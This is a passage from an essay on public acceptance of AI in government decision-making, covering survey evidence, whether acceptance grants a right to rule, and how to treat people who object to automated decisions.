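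A better design would tell separate groups that the AI serves people's interests in 90%, 99%, 99.9% or all cases, then ask each group what failure rate it expects. If acceptance rose steadily with expected reliability, most of the resistance would be about risk. If it levelled off well below the rating for an elected government, people would have some other objection. Even this design would measure reactions to a paragraph of text, with no benefits or prison terms at stake.

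### Whether people would get used to it

People may object to machine rule partly because it is new. The 2021 survey gives some support to this, since over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 liked the idea of algorithms in parliament while most people over 55 did not. But a single survey can't show whether the younger group liked the idea because they grew up with computers or because they were young, and they may turn against it as they age.

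As chatbots spread quickly in 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues reported slightly more agreement in each of three rounds between March and August that AI could make better decisions than people's representatives. The later figure of 36.6% is no higher than the fourth round's. Each round included only about 1,000 people, so changes of a point or two mean little, and the results show no clear trend in either direction.

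Familiarity with automated government can also make people more suspicious of it, as the childcare benefits scandal may have done among Dutch civil servants. People who have been assigned a false debt by a program presumably like automated government less than most survey respondents do, although they know more about it.

Public acceptance therefore depends a good deal on which uses of AI people become familiar with. Years of quick and correct automated payments would probably make more people accept AI in routine cases, but might do little to persuade them that it should have the final say. No country has tried giving AI the final say, and even Albania's AI minister has not yet awarded a tender.

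### Whether acceptance gives a right to rule

If attitudes changed and 80% of a country's people told pollsters that they accepted an AI as their ruler, the AI would have perceived legitimacy, but their acceptance would not give it a right to rule.

Survey answers are also poor evidence of consent. Consent requires knowing roughly what one is agreeing to, but support moved from a quarter to a half when the wording changed, which suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled idea of what they were agreeing to. None of the questions covered how long the AI would stay in place or how anyone could remove it.

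The experiments add another reason for doubt. An official's signature can raise the rating of an automated decision without changing the decision, and Fulay's display raised perceived legitimacy even though everyone still lost. Fulay's purpose was benign, and people did come to understand each other better. But a government that wanted approval could use the same knowledge to win it without changing any decisions, for instance by holding a hearing at which nothing the claimant said could affect the result.

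Low acceptance is a serious problem even for a ruler with a good philosophical claim to rule. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of perceived legitimacy, because people ask who authorised a ruler as well as how well it performs. He gives the example of social media platforms, which let far more people publish and organise, while the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules for speech.

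Abiri proposes that bodies people already recognise as authoritative should make the rules for AI, that reasons should be given in locally familiar forms, and that anyone affected should get an impartial review with a real remedy. These proposals are sensible partly because they would change who holds power as well as how people feel about it, so a review that can overturn a decision is worth having even if it never improves poll results.

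### People who still object

Some objections to automated decisions would disappear with experience. A claimant who thinks the program will get her income wrong may stop worrying after ten correct payments. But better performance won't persuade someone who thinks that only the people affected by a law should make it.

Most participants in the Global Dialogue would never let AI make the rules, so for now the more pressing question is what they owe to the minority who want more AI. That minority has a reasonable claim to AI advice and quick automated decisions where these don't burden anyone else. If opinion shifted and most people wanted more AI, the more pressing question would be what they owe to those who don't.

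For decisions about individuals, the government could let people who object have an official decide instead. If a program made 20,000 decisions a week, a tenth of the people affected asked for an official, and each file took ten minutes, the work would take 333 hours, roughly a week's work for ten officials. The officials would have to decide quickly enough to make the option a real one. If the program answers in a day and the official in eight months, only people who are able to wait that long will use it.

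Nobody can opt out of a national budget or a criminal code in this way, but objecting doesn't give a person a veto either. Many people reject their government and still owe it taxes, and it would be hard to tell patients to wait longer for treatment because 5% of voters dislike software. A persistent minority can reasonably demand what an ordinary opposition has, which is the freedom to organise without penalty, an answer to the objection it actually makes, and a regular chance to end the arrangement by persuading others.

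A majority's acceptance counts for less when other people will bear the consequences. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2020 survey covering 142 countries in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. Executives rarely apply for housing benefit, so they would seldom be affected if AI decided those claims. Few voters will ever be tried in a criminal court, so a large majority could approve of AI sentencing at almost no risk to themselves. Before a government relies on public support for automating a decision, it should at least ask the people subject to it and report their answers separately.
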